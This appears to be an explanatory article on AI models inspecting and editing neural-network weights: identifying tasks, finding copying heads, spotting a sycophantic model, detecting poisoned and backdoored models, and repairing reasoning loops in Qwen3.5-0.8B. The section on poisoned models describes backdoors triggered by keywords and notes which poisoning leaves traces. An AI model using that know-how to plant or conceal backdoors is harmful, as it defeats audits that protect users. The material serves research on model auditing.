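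The image generators in the second experiment are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Astra recognised all three shapes but drew outlines, whereas the generators draw filled shapes. Opus 5.5 was less reliable on Kundu's generators. It described handwritten digits in all seven runs on the circle network, including two where Kundu had reordered the hidden units. In one, it noted that the strongest units seemed to trace a ring but still answered "digits". Small generators of grey images often do draw digits, so Opus 5.5 fell back on a likely answer.

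### A picture in the input layer

People can recognise the games too, if they plot the right numbers. The blogger Sean Goedecke, who argues that language models aren't superhuman at reading weights, showed that a few lines of code turn the first layer into a heatmap. Goworek and colleagues made the same maps for their networks. The brightness of input i is the combined size of its weights w_ij to all the hidden units j:

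n_i = √( Σ_j w_ij² )

On these maps, the player's channel shows a horizontal row for the paddle in Breakout, a column for Pong, maze corridors for Pac-Man, and a vertical band for the chicken crossing the road in Freeway.

The pictures come from the way networks learn. The gradient for a first-layer weight is the input multiplied by a factor δ_j that depends on the hidden unit:

∂L/∂w_ij = x_i · δ_j

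If the paddle never enters a cell, that input is always 0, so the gradient is 0 and the weight keeps its small random starting value. The map therefore shows roughly where each kind of object appeared during training. The first layer also contains most of the network's weights. Its four channels each have 100 cells with 32 weights per cell, which makes 12,800 of the 17,253 weights.

Shuffling the weights erases the picture, so the fall to chance shows that Astra and Opus 5.5 use the arrangement of the weights, but not that they follow the computation through the later layers. Shuffling only the weights in the later layers would help test whether they do.

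This difference matters for diagnosis. In the boat network above, a 2 in the second layer causes the fault, and swapping just the two lines under W1 removes both errors. But each input has one first-layer weight of 1 and one of 0 both before and after the swap, so both heatmaps show the object and the background as equally bright.

### Three unfamiliar games

To test whether Astra could read more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that weren't in the MIT study. They used the same board, channels and actions, and asked Astra about each network three times.

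In one game, Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up in nine holes, and the player has to walk to one and hit it by choosing the action that normally means "do nothing". Astra found the nine holes in a three-by-three grid, noticed that some held something dangerous, and named the game in all three runs. An earlier network with much less training had used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six, so it was clearly reading the board rather than remembering the game. But it thought the player collects a mole by stepping on it, and it mistook the hitting action for one the player avoids.

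In another game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that moves along the bottom row and fires upwards. Astra described a player that descends past moving hazards to a moving target on the bottom row, which is almost exactly right. It also correctly identified that "up" has no effect. However, it never identified the target as the source of the hazards, and it called the game Frogger all three times.

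In the last game, the player is a shooter who can't leave the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire instead of moving. In one run, Astra reasoned that a player who never leaves the row but has strong weights for "up" and "down" must use those actions for something else. It suggested a shooting gallery, with 64% confidence, and marked this as an inference. In the other two runs, it described targets to catch. It did not identify in any run that a missed shot comes back around the board and can hit the player.

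The run with the shooting gallery is the best evidence that Astra can sometimes infer a game's rules from weights. Astra had to combine the player's position with the output weights for two actions, which the input heatmap alone wouldn't reveal. But it did this in one run out of three, and an engineer who didn't know the game couldn't have told which answer to believe.

### Networks without a board

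Kundu's Atari networks receive 128 bytes of the console's memory instead of an image, and neighbouring numbers in that memory needn't be related. Opus 5.5 still named Pong and Freeway in all five attempts and Breakout in four of five, but it never named Ms. Pac-Man.

Claude looked for the bytes with unusually large weights and the actions that the output layer favoured. In Freeway, where the chicken has to go up, every "up" action had a large positive constant. For Pong and Breakout, Claude matched the important bytes to memory maps that other researchers had published, such as one listing byte 99 as the ball's horizontal position in Breakout. It found these bytes from the weights, but relied on recall to know what they held. In Ms. Pac-Man, it also found the important bytes but did not remember a map that fitted them. Claude could partly tell when it was wrong, since its confidence averaged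 23% on wrong answers and 71% on right ones.

Claude's confidence was a worse guide on another set of networks, which perform simple control tasks such as balancing a pole. Kundu added unused inputs and actions to give the networks the same shape, but accidentally chose the shape of a well-known task, LunarLander. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, with about 82% confidence when it was wrong. Kundu tried again with a different shape, which also turned out to belong to a benchmark, and Claude named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts. It was right in all seven attempts in which it considered that some inputs might be unused. One of those answers used the same fact that produces the heatmaps, which is that the weights on an input that is always 0 get no gradient, so they should still look as they did before training.

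Across these tests and the one on shapes, Kundu also included ten untrained networks, and Claude recognised all ten as untrained. An examiner that always guessed a familiar task would have failed this control. But telling whether a network has been trained is much easier than working out what it learned, and Claude could often do it from the range of the weights alone.

### Training language and copying heads

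For language models, the MIT team asked about parts deeper inside the network. An *attention head* brings information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. A *copying head* helps the model continue repeated sequences. If "xq" appeared earlier and the text has just reached another "x", the head uses what followed the first "x" to raise the probability of "q".

Four weight matrices determine what a head does, and they combine into two products. If x is the list of activations at the current position and y is the list at an earlier one, then:

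attention score = x · (W_Q W_Kᵀ) · yᵀ

information copied = y · (W_V W_O)

The first product determines which tokens the head attends to, and the second determines what information it outputs from them. An examiner can calculate both from the weights without running the model. If a head's second product returns something close to its input, the head may be a copying head.

Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the middle layers of three small models that predict text one character at a time. One was trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Latin letters, and one on English. The team withheld the parts that link characters to activations, so Astra couldn't look up which characters were in a model's vocabulary. Using code, Astra listed exactly the copying heads that the team had measured, and named the right language twice for each model. It used the matrix multiplication method described above,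 which Elhage and others had published in 2021 and which the team hadn't mentioned.

Opus 5.5 reproduced half of this on Kundu's models. It named the measured copying head in all 15 runs, though for two of the models it usually listed some weaker heads as well. For the language, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, so a test on the English model alone would have given a perfect score. It had estimated how many different characters each model handles, and its estimates for the Python model were two to four times as high as those for the other two, as one would expect given the symbols in code, but it interpreted every estimate as English.

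In a post that Goworek and colleagues cite, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the MIT study cool but didn't think it showed anything spooky. He thought Astra was "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research", which is the study of the computations inside networks. The copying heads support his view, because both models found them with a known method. Fazl Barez, a researcher at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that the ability probably emerged only because Astra's training had included earlier experiments of this kind by people.

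### Which model is the sycophant?

The test of sycophancy is closer to a real audit. Both teams fine-tuned pairs of models from Gemma 3 270M, a small language model. Kundu trained both models in each pair on the same questions, each with a suggestion from a user who wasn't sure. One model learned to give the correct answer and the other to repeat the suggestion. The examiner had to identify which was which.

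Working from the weights alone, Astra was wrong in all four attempts, while Opus 5.5 was right in all six. These results don't show that Opus is better at the task, because Kundu's setup made it easier for Opus in at least two ways.

The first is that Kundu supplied the vocabulary and the *embedding*, the matrix that turns each token into activations and, in this model, also turns activations back into tokens. With these, Claude could calculate how strongly each head would copy the token "A" from the prompt to the answer. It couldn't otherwise have known which directions in the weight matrices stand for "A". Kundu can't tell from the MIT post how much of this Astra had, though one of Astra's answers suggests it had at least the output layer.

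The training data also made the sycophant easier to find. About half of Kundu's items were multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D or 1 to 4, so the sycophant largely had to copy one of eight tokens. The honest models did no better than chance on these questions. Claude therefore had to find the model that copies labels more strongly, which it did by comparing heads in the last few layers. Sycophancy in an ordinary assistant, which may flatter a user in any words, wouldn't leave such a simple trace.

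The samples are also small. Someone guessing would get all six answers right once in 64 tries, but Claude gave the same answer both times for each pair, so it may be fairer to count three successes, which guessing would produce once in eight tries. Astra's four failures would happen by chance once in 16.

In the second part, the examiners also had a tool that let them run the models on their own prompts and see which tokens each head attended to, but not what the models wrote. Astra then identified the sycophant in all three pairs, and Opus again did so in six of six runs. The explanations also improved. Kundu used 200 prompts Claude hadn't seen to test whether the heads it named pay much more attention to the user's suggestion in the sycophant than in the honest model. All six heads named with the tool passed, and all six named from the weights alone failed. The failed heads might still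 copy labels, as Claude had claimed. An attention test can't check that, and Kundu didn't try switching the heads off.

### Looking for a poisoned model

The MIT post suggests that examiners might one day find hidden problems in a model without running it, but reports no test of this. Goworek and colleagues tested the idea. They trained a clean language model with 190 million weights and two poisoned ones that output gibberish whenever a certain keyword appears. They included poisoned examples throughout the training of one, and made the other by training the clean model further on poisoned examples. Astra had to identify the poisoned model when given a clean one and a poisoned one. It could open their files as plain text but could not run any code.

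Other tests used *adapters*, small sets of extra weights from fine-tuning. Two harmless adapters made a model talk as if to a child or like a gloomy robot, and two malicious ones made it lie or run a scam. Astra received one harmless and one malicious adapter. In the last test, the malicious adapter had a backdoor that stayed inactive until a keyword appeared, then made the model insert harmful links or refuse to help.

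Someone who guesses has a probability of 1/2 of being right each time, so the chance of at least m right answers in n attempts is:

P = Σ_{k=m}^{n} C(n, k) / 2ⁿ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the probability of at least 7 successes in 10 attempts is (120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024, or about 17%.

| Test | Astra's right answers | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
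|---|---|---|
| Poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Poisoned afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Malicious adapter | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Backdoored adapter, high effort | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| Backdoored adapter, extra-high effort | 17 of 32 | 43% |

Only the first and third results are hard to explain by guessing, and even there the formula wrongly assumes that the attempts are independent, when the same few models were used repeatedly. If Astra had ranked the four ordinary adapters by some irrelevant property, there would have been a one in six chance of the two malicious adapters coming out on top, because there are six ways to pick two out of four. Astra would then have been right about every pair. Likewise, a consistent preference for one of two language models has an even chance of being right ten times in a row. The repeats show that Astra's choices were consistent, but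 not how well it would do on a different poisoned model.

Astra's reasons are therefore at least as informative as its score. For the model poisoned throughout training, it cited a handful of special tokens every time. These tokens hardly ever appear in ordinary text, and their embeddings still looked untrained in the clean model but had changed in the poisoned one. As with the board cells in the heatmap, training doesn't change the weights for an input that never occurs. The clue was probably a real trace of the poison, since the gibberish in the poisoned examples came from the whole vocabulary, including special tokens.

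But Astra mistook the special tokens for the trigger. The actual trigger was an ordinary-looking keyword in angle brackets. An engineer who believed Astra's explanation would have blocked the special tokens, and the model would still have produced gibberish after the keyword. An attacker who made the gibberish from common words might not have left this clue.

Astra's account of the model poisoned afterwards was also wrong. Astra mostly pointed to the output weights for the token that ends a text, and concluded that the model had learned to stop early. For the malicious adapters, it described which layers had changed most but never reported that one adapter makes the model lie or that another makes it run a scam. In the 64 attempts with backdoored adapters, it never named the keyword or the behaviour.

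One reason may be that an examiner can read so little of a model this way. At Kundu's lower rate of 2.6 tokens per weight, two models with 190 million weights each come to about a billion tokens. Goworek and colleagues gave the same task to Qwen3.8-27B, and the runs that used all 300 turns took in about 10 million tokens, about 1% of that total. Qwen still picked the model poisoned throughout training in 23 of the 28 runs that finished, so a spot check can be enough to notice something odd. To find the trigger, an examiner would have to know where to look in the other 99% or use code to search.

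## Why did different repairs stop the same model from looping?

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba, often repeats the same few lines of reasoning until it reaches the answer's length limit. This fault is much easier to see than the one in the poisoned model Astra searched for, because Astra had no example of what the poison did. In the last experiment of the MIT study, Astra stopped most of the loops by editing the model's weights. Other researchers then stopped them by editing other parts of the same model. The fault is therefore a good test of how much people can learn about a cause from a successful repair.

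### The looping fault

In thinking mode, Qwen3.5-0.8B writes out its reasoning, then a marker that ends the reasoning, then its answer. The MIT team tested this mode on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response. The model reached the limit in 93% of its responses and got 7.9% right.

How often the model loops depends on its settings. *Temperature* controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Kundu found that 92.2% of answers reached the limit at a temperature of 0.6, which the MIT team used. At 1.0, this fell to 80.4%, and accuracy rose from 7.8% to 19.6%. With thinking mode off, none of 256 answers to easy problems reached the limit.

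The simplest way to stop the loops is to turn thinking off. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reports that the unedited model then scores 41.0% on MATH-500. With thinking on, an edit raises the score from 7.9% to 48.1%. This makes thinking mode usable, but the score is only about 7 points higher than the unedited model's with thinking off.

### What Astra changed

Astra could use Python but not gradients. It could make up to 50 requests, each of which ran the model on a batch of practice problems from the training sets of MATH and GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems.

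*Tree-Ising* (Salloum and Ali, 2026) calculates the cost from the released logs. Astra used all 50 requests, took 158 turns and processed 89.7 million tokens. The work lasted 15.6 hours and cost about $312. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that the successful session lasted about 20.3 hours, but the figure from the logs is probably more reliable.

Astra traced the loops to the MLPs of layers 15 and 19. An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) is the part of a layer that processes each position in the text separately. In this model, each MLP has 3,584 neurons, which together output a list of 1,024 numbers. The layer adds this list to the *residual stream*, a running total that passes from layer to layer.

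Each neuron has an *output column*, the 1,024 weights that determine what it adds to this stream. If a_j is the activation of neuron j and w_j is its output column, the MLP's output is:

m = Σ a_j · w_j

A *direction* is a list u of 1,024 numbers whose squares add up to 1. Multiplying u and the residual stream number by number and adding the products gives the amount of the stream that lies along u. Astra found a direction that stayed active during loops and changed how strongly 64 neurons in each of the two layers write along it. The edit changed 2 · 64 · 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or about 0.016% of the model.

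The table gives the MIT results, as Kundu lists them, for the original model and for edits that Astra made with different numbers of requests. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| | Original | 10 requests | 25 requests | 50 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 12.3% | 14.1% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 25.7% | 25.1% | 67.1% |
| IFEval | 21.0% | 49.0% | 39.9% | 62.3% |
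| MATH-500 answers that reached the limit | 93.0% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 33.1% |

Only the edit made with 50 requests removed most of the loops. It also improved Astra's IFEval score, even though Astra had practised only on maths. Looping had evidently been harming its performance on other tasks too.

### Flipping a direction instead of removing it

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that Astra weakened the signal behind the loops. Syed compared the edited weights with the originals and found that the change to each of the 64 columns follows a more drastic formula:

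w′ = w − 6 · (u · w) · u

Subtracting (u · w) u once would remove the part of the column that lies along u. Subtracting it six times multiplies that part by −5, so the neuron's contribution along u reverses and becomes five times as large. For example, if u is (1, 0) and a column is (0.2, 0.5), removing the direction gives (0, 0.5), while Astra's formula gives (−1, 0.5).

The two descriptions are compatible. The reversed neurons counteract whatever the rest of the network writes along u, so the total falls. On looping texts, Syed measured how closely the residual stream lines up with u, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Astra's edit reduced this from 0.214 to 0.065 at layer 15 and from 0.244 to 0.099 at layer 19.

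Before the edit, the 64 neurons wrote 40% to 56% more along u on looping texts than on finished ones. This correlation doesn't show that the neurons caused the loops. Multiplying their contribution by −5, as Astra's edit does, can stop a loop even if they are a minor source of the signal. For example, suppose a loop continues as long as some total is above zero, and the 64 neurons contribute 1 to it while the rest of the network contributes 3. Removing the neurons' contribution leaves 3, so the loop continues. Multiplying it by −5 gives −5 + 3 = −2, so the loop stops.

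### Claude's edits at the output

Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same model, with 10, 25 or 50 practice runs of 64 problems each. The instructions mentioned neither loops nor Astra's solution. The three edits raised the MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 51.4%, 55.2% and 58.1%.

Claude's practice tool also returned average activations for each layer, separately for answers that hit the limit and answers that finished. Claude could have used these to look for an internal direction like Astra's, but it made all three of its edits at the output, after the last layer.

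One part of these edits scales the *final norm*, a step that brings the residual stream to a standard size and multiplies it by learned weights. The model then calculates a score z_v for every possible token v, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ exp(z_w / T)

Here T is the temperature, and the sum covers all tokens w. Multiplying the norm's weights by a number c changes every score from z to c · z, which has the same effect as changing the temperature from T to T / c. A c below 1 therefore makes unlikely tokens more likely.

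This can be enough to break a loop. Suppose the token that continues the loop has a score of 1.5 and the only alternative has a score of 0. At a temperature of 0.6, the model has a 92% chance of continuing the loop at each step and a 21% chance of doing so 20 times in a row. If c is 0.6, the effective temperature is 1.0, and these probabilities fall to 82% and 2%.

To measure this effect, Kundu scaled the norm without making Claude's other changes. The model then got 20.9% to 22.1% on MATH-500. Scaling the norm accounts for about a third of the gain in maths and nearly all of the gain on IFEval. The maths results are close to the 19.6% that the unedited model reached at a temperature of 1.0. They need not match exactly, partly because the sampling program subtracts a fixed penalty from the scores of tokens already used, and that penalty has a larger effect when those scores are smaller.

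The rest of Claude's edit changed the scores of "Wait", a word that often starts another round of reasoning, and of the marker that ends the reasoning. This part works because these two tokens largely decide whether the model continues or stops. But it works whatever makes the model favour "Wait", so it doesn't explain that preference.

### A gradient edit that adds a constant

Syed asked whether the repair needed a frontier model. With thinking off, Qwen3.5-0.8B can solve many problems in the MATH training set. Syed collected its correct answers and rewrote them as short pieces of reasoning followed by the marker and the answer. Syed then calculated the gradient for every weight in the main matrices and trained only the weights with the largest gradients.

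With a 4,096-token limit, the unedited model scored 15.4%. Training 140 weights raised this to 39.0%, and training 139,750 raised it to 45.5%. Each run took 2 to 9 minutes on one processor, and 50 example answers were enough.

As a control, Syed trained weights at random positions. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights reached only 16.3%, compared with 42.9% for the same number chosen by gradient. With 139,750 weights, random selection reached 43.4%, almost as good as selection by gradient. So an edit about the size of Astra's can stop the loops even if its positions are random, provided that training sets the values. The small size of Astra's edit, 0.016% of the weights, is therefore not evidence that Astra found a specific location for the fault.

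Of the 1,398 weights in the smaller gradient edits, 888 lie in four columns in layers 0 to 2. Each column carries the output of one *channel* in the attention part of a layer, and each of these channels has nearly the same value at every position. For example, one in layer 2 averages −2.69 and typically varies by 0.07. If training raises one of its outgoing weights by 0.1, the layer adds about −0.27 to the residual stream at every position.

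The edit therefore works much like changing a constant. The boat network needed a new constant before it could answer all four cases correctly. Qwen's layers have no constants to adjust, so training changed the weights on inputs that hardly vary.

Syed tested this explanation by training only the four columns, which worked as well as the 1,398-weight edit. Training four random columns mostly failed. Syed then left the model's weights unchanged and added three fixed lists of numbers to its activations, one in each of the first three layers. On 96 problems, this model got 45.8% right, compared with 42.7% for the model with edited columns and 11.5% for the original. This is good evidence for how the four-column edit works, but Syed didn't test whether the other weights in the larger edits act the same way.

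The 510 weights outside the four columns matter too. With only the 888 weights in those columns, the model finished its reasoning in about 60 of 500 answers. With only the other 510, it finished in about 65, and with both groups, in about 342. Because the groups work so much better together, no single group accounts for a fixed share of the improvement.

### Does the gradient edit act through Astra's direction?

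The four-column edit doesn't seem to directly reduce activity along Astra's direction. When Syed ran the edited model on looping texts, the residual stream lined up with the direction about as closely as before. The alignment went from 0.214 to 0.206 in layer 15 and from 0.244 to 0.251 in layer 19. But these texts came from the original model's loops, so the edited model might still have less activity along the direction when it writes its own text.

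Syed also measured how likely each model was to write the marker that ends its reasoning. At the points where the edited model stopped, the original model typically gave the marker a probability of about 88%. The original can therefore end a finished piece of reasoning, but it rarely produces one. Inside the original's loops, the edited model typically gave the marker a probability of only about 0.3%, even at the most favourable point in each text. The gradient edit seems to work more by keeping the model from entering a loop than by helping it leave one.

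The two edits also behave differently at different length limits. Syed tested both with the MIT settings:

- With Astra's edit, the model got 6.7% at 4,096 tokens, 27.5% at about 16,000 and 52.1% at 32,768. Half of its answers were longer than 23,000 tokens.
- With the 1,398-weight gradient edit, it got 39.5% at 4,096 tokens and 45.7% at 32,768. Half of its answers were shorter than 1,200 tokens.

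In a separate test at about 8,000 tokens, the model with Astra's edit finished its reasoning in only 45 of 500 answers, so the edit is a poor repair for anyone who has to keep answers short.

At the full limit, the model with Astra's edit finished 67.8% of its answers and got 76.8% of those right. With the gradient edit, it finished 87.6% but got only 52.2% of those right. Some of this gap in accuracy may arise because the problems it finished with Astra's edit were easier.

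Syed then added the 139,750-weight gradient edit, at half strength, to Astra's edit. This raised the score to 62.2% and roughly halved the average answer length. Syed picked the strength from three values using MATH-500 itself, so the score is probably a little too high, but quarter strength also gave 59.8%. The gradient edit alone, at half strength, reached 46.7%. Such a large gain from combining the edits would be surprising if both did exactly the same thing. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning and the weakened gradient edit helps the model stop when it is done.

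The improved reasoning, if real, appears only when the model thinks at length, since neither edit raised the MATH-500 score with thinking off. The gradient edit also failed to carry over to programming problems. With it, the model finished its reasoning 36 times out of 164, compared with 61 for the original model and 105 with Astra's edit. A repair that removed a general cause of looping should help with more than maths, so this result favours Astra's edit.

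### Which layer holds the fault?

Salloum and Ali edited the same two layers as Astra but used a search program to select the weights. They measured activations on looping and productive text, then searched for changes that would push the output away from a looping direction while leaving productive text mostly unaffected. Each change multiplied a weight by a factor such as −1, 2 or 1/2. Their edit changed 112,630 weights, and the model scored 54.6% on MATH-500 with it, compared with 51.7% with Astra's edit in the same test.

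Their method took 31 minutes and cost about $0.90, but they reused Astra's choice of layers and designed the method after reading the logs. Like Astra's edit, it does more than cancel a signal. Its push against the looping direction is more than six times as large as what each of the two layers normally writes along that direction.

Salloum and Ali also checked whether a simple scan would have found the same layers. They measured how much more each MLP writes along the looping direction during loops. Layers 15, 19 and 23 stood out. They excluded layer 23, the last one, because it writes directly into the output, but they made this rule after seeing the scores. A different method, which used gradients to estimate each layer's effect on the loop, ranked layers 14, 21, 18 and 16 highest.

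Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, running three more searches on Qwen3.5-0.8B with 50 requests each. They didn't allow changes to the final norm, which ruled out part of Claude's solution. In all three searches, Astra chose to edit the MLP in layer 23.

The first repair changed 1,023 weights in a single column and raised the MATH-500 score by 29.45 points, to 37.8%. The second changed over a million weights and raised the score by 5 points, and the third changed almost two million and raised it by 27.3. Luck clearly affects such searches, so it may partly explain the MIT team's jump from 14.1% with 25 requests to 48.1% with 50.

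According to *Keel* (2026), editors traced loops in related Qwen3.5 models that also process images to yet another location, the attention outputs of the middle layers. Salloum and Ali point out that layers 15, 19 and 23 all use full attention, which can copy exactly from far back in a text, as a loop requires. Most of the model's other layers use a form of attention that needs less computation. The MLPs in layers 15, 19 and 23 might therefore be responding to text that attention has already copied.

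### List loops in Gemma 4

Repairs to another family of models show that a successful edit can be misleading. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examines Google's Gemma 4 models, which sometimes loop when they write long factual lists. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 entries right, then wrote "Volans" for all the others.

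Lazaridis and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the repeated token, then tested edits on whole answers. In E2B, reversing the sign of one neuron's output column removed all 13 loops in 128 test answers, but they had used the same prompts to choose the neuron. On 96 new answers, the edit prevented five loops and caused three new ones, so the total fell only from 6 to 4. The number of answers that ended naturally fell from 90 to 81.

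Changing a second neuron as well reduced the loops in the new answers from 6 to 1, but the share of correct list items that the model included fell from 79.5% to 69.5%. Counting loops alone would not have revealed this drop, because a list can be incomplete without repeating anything.

Across four Gemma models, the selected edits reduced the number of new answers that looped from 46 to 12 out of 384. Lazaridis and colleagues also made five random edits of the same kind and size in each model. The selected edits clearly beat the random ones in the E4B model, and in E2B and the 31B model under some settings. In the 26B model, they did no better than the random edits, so there is no evidence that the parts chosen there were specific to looping.

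The team also found that the best place to edit differed from the place where a loop showed up. In E2B, switching off layers 13 to 15 affected the repeated token most, but the best edits were in layers 10 and 12. The ranking of neurons changed greatly between looping answers, even for the same prompt. When the team zeroed the three highest-ranked neurons in layer 10, four loops remained, so other neurons could keep a loop going without them.

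In the two largest models, stopping the repetition often exposed a different failure. The models generated thousands of tokens of self-corrections about a fact, such as the title of a television episode, without reaching a final answer. Lazaridis and colleagues suspect that the models lack the fact. If so, missing knowledge partly caused the loop, and editing the loop can't supply that knowledge.

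### A model that rarely loops

The MIT team also asked Astra to improve the maths of Gemma 3 270M, an older and smaller model that reached its length limit in only 8.5% of answers. Its MATH-500 score started at 6.8% and never rose above 7.7%, whether Astra had 5, 10, 25 or 50 requests. Claude did no better in Kundu's replication, where the score fell by 0.8 points, a change within the margin of error.

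The Russian article *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026) explains the result by saying that ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra were not caused by a single local fault. That is plausible, and it fits the view that the Qwen edits removed an obstacle rather than adding ability. But Gemma 3 270M differs from Qwen in size and training as well as in how often it loops, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of looping. Syed's tests with thinking off are a better control because they use the same model without its loops, and the edits didn't improve maths there either.

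### What the successful edits have in common

The table compares the repairs of Qwen3.5-0.8B at the full length limit.

| Study | What the edit changed | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | MLPs in layers 15 and 19, 131,072 weights | 48.1% |
| Salloum and Ali | MLPs in layers 15 and 19, 112,630 weights | 54.6% |
| Hu and colleagues, best of three | MLP in layer 23, 1,023 weights | 37.8% |
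| Kundu | final norm and the scores of two tokens | 51.4% to 58.1% |
| Syed | 1,398 weights, mostly in layers 0 to 2 | 45.7% |

Small differences in scores between studies mean little, because scores for Astra's edit alone ranged from 48.1% to 55.7%, depending on who tested it and whether they counted unfinished answers.

Each edit is enough on its own to prevent many of the loops, but this does not show that the part it changed is the only cause, or even a cause. A loop happens only if the model starts repeating itself, keeps giving the repeated text a high probability and picks that text again each time. Interrupting any of these steps can end the loop, so edits to early layers, middle layers and the output can all work.

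An edit can also work by adding something that overrides the fault. Pushing against a car can stop it from rolling downhill, but that doesn't mean the car rolled because the push was missing. The fixed lists of numbers that Syed added to the early layers and Astra's reversed direction could both work this way.

The looping may originate in training. Syed cites earlier work that traces looping in reasoning models to errors in what they learned, which a higher temperature only partly hides. Kundu's test of the final norm is consistent with the point about temperature, since most of the loops' effect on accuracy remained.

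### Tests that would separate the explanations

The simplest test would be to repeat Astra's edit with a factor of 0 instead of −5, which removes the 64 neurons' contribution along u without reversing it. If the loops stopped, that would mean the model needs this contribution to keep looping. If they continued, Astra's edit must work by opposing a signal that comes mostly from elsewhere. Researchers should also apply the factor of −5 to random directions in the same columns, to check whether any strong disturbance there would stop the loops.

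A second test could show whether the gradient edit depends on Astra's direction after all. While the gradient-edited model writes its own answers, a program could hold activity along u at the level the original model shows during loops. If the loops came back, and an equal push along random directions didn't bring them back, activity along u would be a step in looping that both repairs interrupt. If the loops stayed away, the gradient edit would not need to lower activity along u to work, and that activity alone would not be enough to make the edited model loop.

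Salloum and Ali calculated their looping direction from text that was already repeating, so activity along it could be a result of repetition rather than its cause. Researchers could test this by taking texts in which the original model looped and having each edited model continue them from two points, one just before the first repetition and one after several. An edit that helped only at the first point would prevent loops from starting, while one that also helped at the second would let the model escape loops that had already started.

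## Do weight repairs work on other faults?

Edits in several different places stopped Qwen3.5-0.8B from looping, so a successful repair doesn't necessarily show where the fault lies. Researchers had encountered this problem years earlier, when they used human-designed algorithms to change single facts in language models.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model stores a fact. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then added noise to the tower's name until the model no longer answered "Paris", and then restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring those in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, did the most to recover the answer, and the MLPs there seemed to be responsible.

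Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the output matrix W of one such MLP as a lookup table. The activations that enter it for the tower's name form a key k, and W·k is the value that comes out. ROME finds a new value v that makes the model answer "Rome", then changes the matrix:

W′ = W + (v − W·k) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, and C⁻¹ keeps the effect on other common keys small.

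In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this kind of tracing finds the best layer to edit. They found almost no relation between how strongly tracing pointed to a layer and how well an edit there replaced the fact. Edits also worked in layers where tracing had not placed the fact. These results don't contradict the tracing results, because tracing identifies activations that can restore the original answer, while an edit only has to override that answer somewhere before the output.

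Later work gives mixed evidence on whether the location of an edit matters. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes a case in which optimised edits at random places worked as well as adjusting the whole model. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) reports that edits to the parts that look up a fact held up better when the question was asked in a different form, and were harder to undo by retraining. Location may therefore matter more for how well an edit lasts than for whether it works at first.

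### Correcting, replacing and masking

People use "repair" for three different changes. An editor can *correct* the part that causes the errors, *replace* the network's method with another one, or *mask* the errors by adding something that pushes the output the other way. The table shows an example of each for the boat network, x1 + 2·x2 − 1, which wrongly outputs yes for water alone and no for a boat alone.

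| Change | New network | Water alone | Boat alone | Effect of the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | x1 − 0.5 | right | right | gone |
| Replacement | 101·x1 + 2·x2 − 51 | right | right | still there, but overruled |
| Masking | x1 + 2·x2 − 2.5 | right | wrong | unchanged |

The replacement adds a rule, 100·x1 − 50, on top of the old network. This rule would give the right answers whatever the old network's weights were, as long as they were small, so its success does not confirm any diagnosis of those weights. The masked network, which differs only in having a lower constant, still relies on the background.

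### Textbook controllers inside trained networks

Most repairs to game-playing and control networks at least partly replace the trained network. In the MIT study, Takehi and colleagues gave Astra a network that drove a simulated car into a ramp, where it stalled. Astra couldn't run code or test its answer. It changed 3.5% of the 171,664 weights in one reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 trials. According to Kundu, the edit added a separate path through a few units in each layer. This path switches off once the car has cleared the ramp, and the trained network then controls the car.

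Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 two similar problems and five independent attempts at each, again without letting it test its edits. In MountainCar, a car in a valley has to swing back and forth to gather enough speed to reach a flag. Kundu had rewarded the network for any progress to the right, so it always pushed right and never reached the flag. Claude's best edit raised the network's success rate from 0% to 100% over 1,024 trials, and the other four reached 99.9%.

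The diagnosis was correct. Claude recognised that the output layer always favoured pushing right, and that the engine is too weak to climb the hill directly. But its edits didn't restore a balance among the trained units. They turned one hidden unit into a detector of the car's direction:

h = tanh(1000 · v)

Here v is the car's velocity. Even when v is only 0.01, h is almost exactly 1, and when the car moves the other way h is almost exactly −1. The edited network uses h to push the car in the direction it is already moving, which is the textbook solution. Four of the edits cut off the other units, and the fifth left them in place but far outweighed them.

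In LunarLander, the network hovered and never landed. Claude's best edit made it land between the flags in 85.6% of trials, but none of the five attempts met Kundu's 90% standard. All five rebuilt, from memory, a hand-written landing program that comes with the simulation software and lands between the flags in 80.3% of the same trials. Kundu calls the edits "grafted controllers, not repairs". Translating the program into weights without a test took skill, but it didn't require understanding the faulty network.

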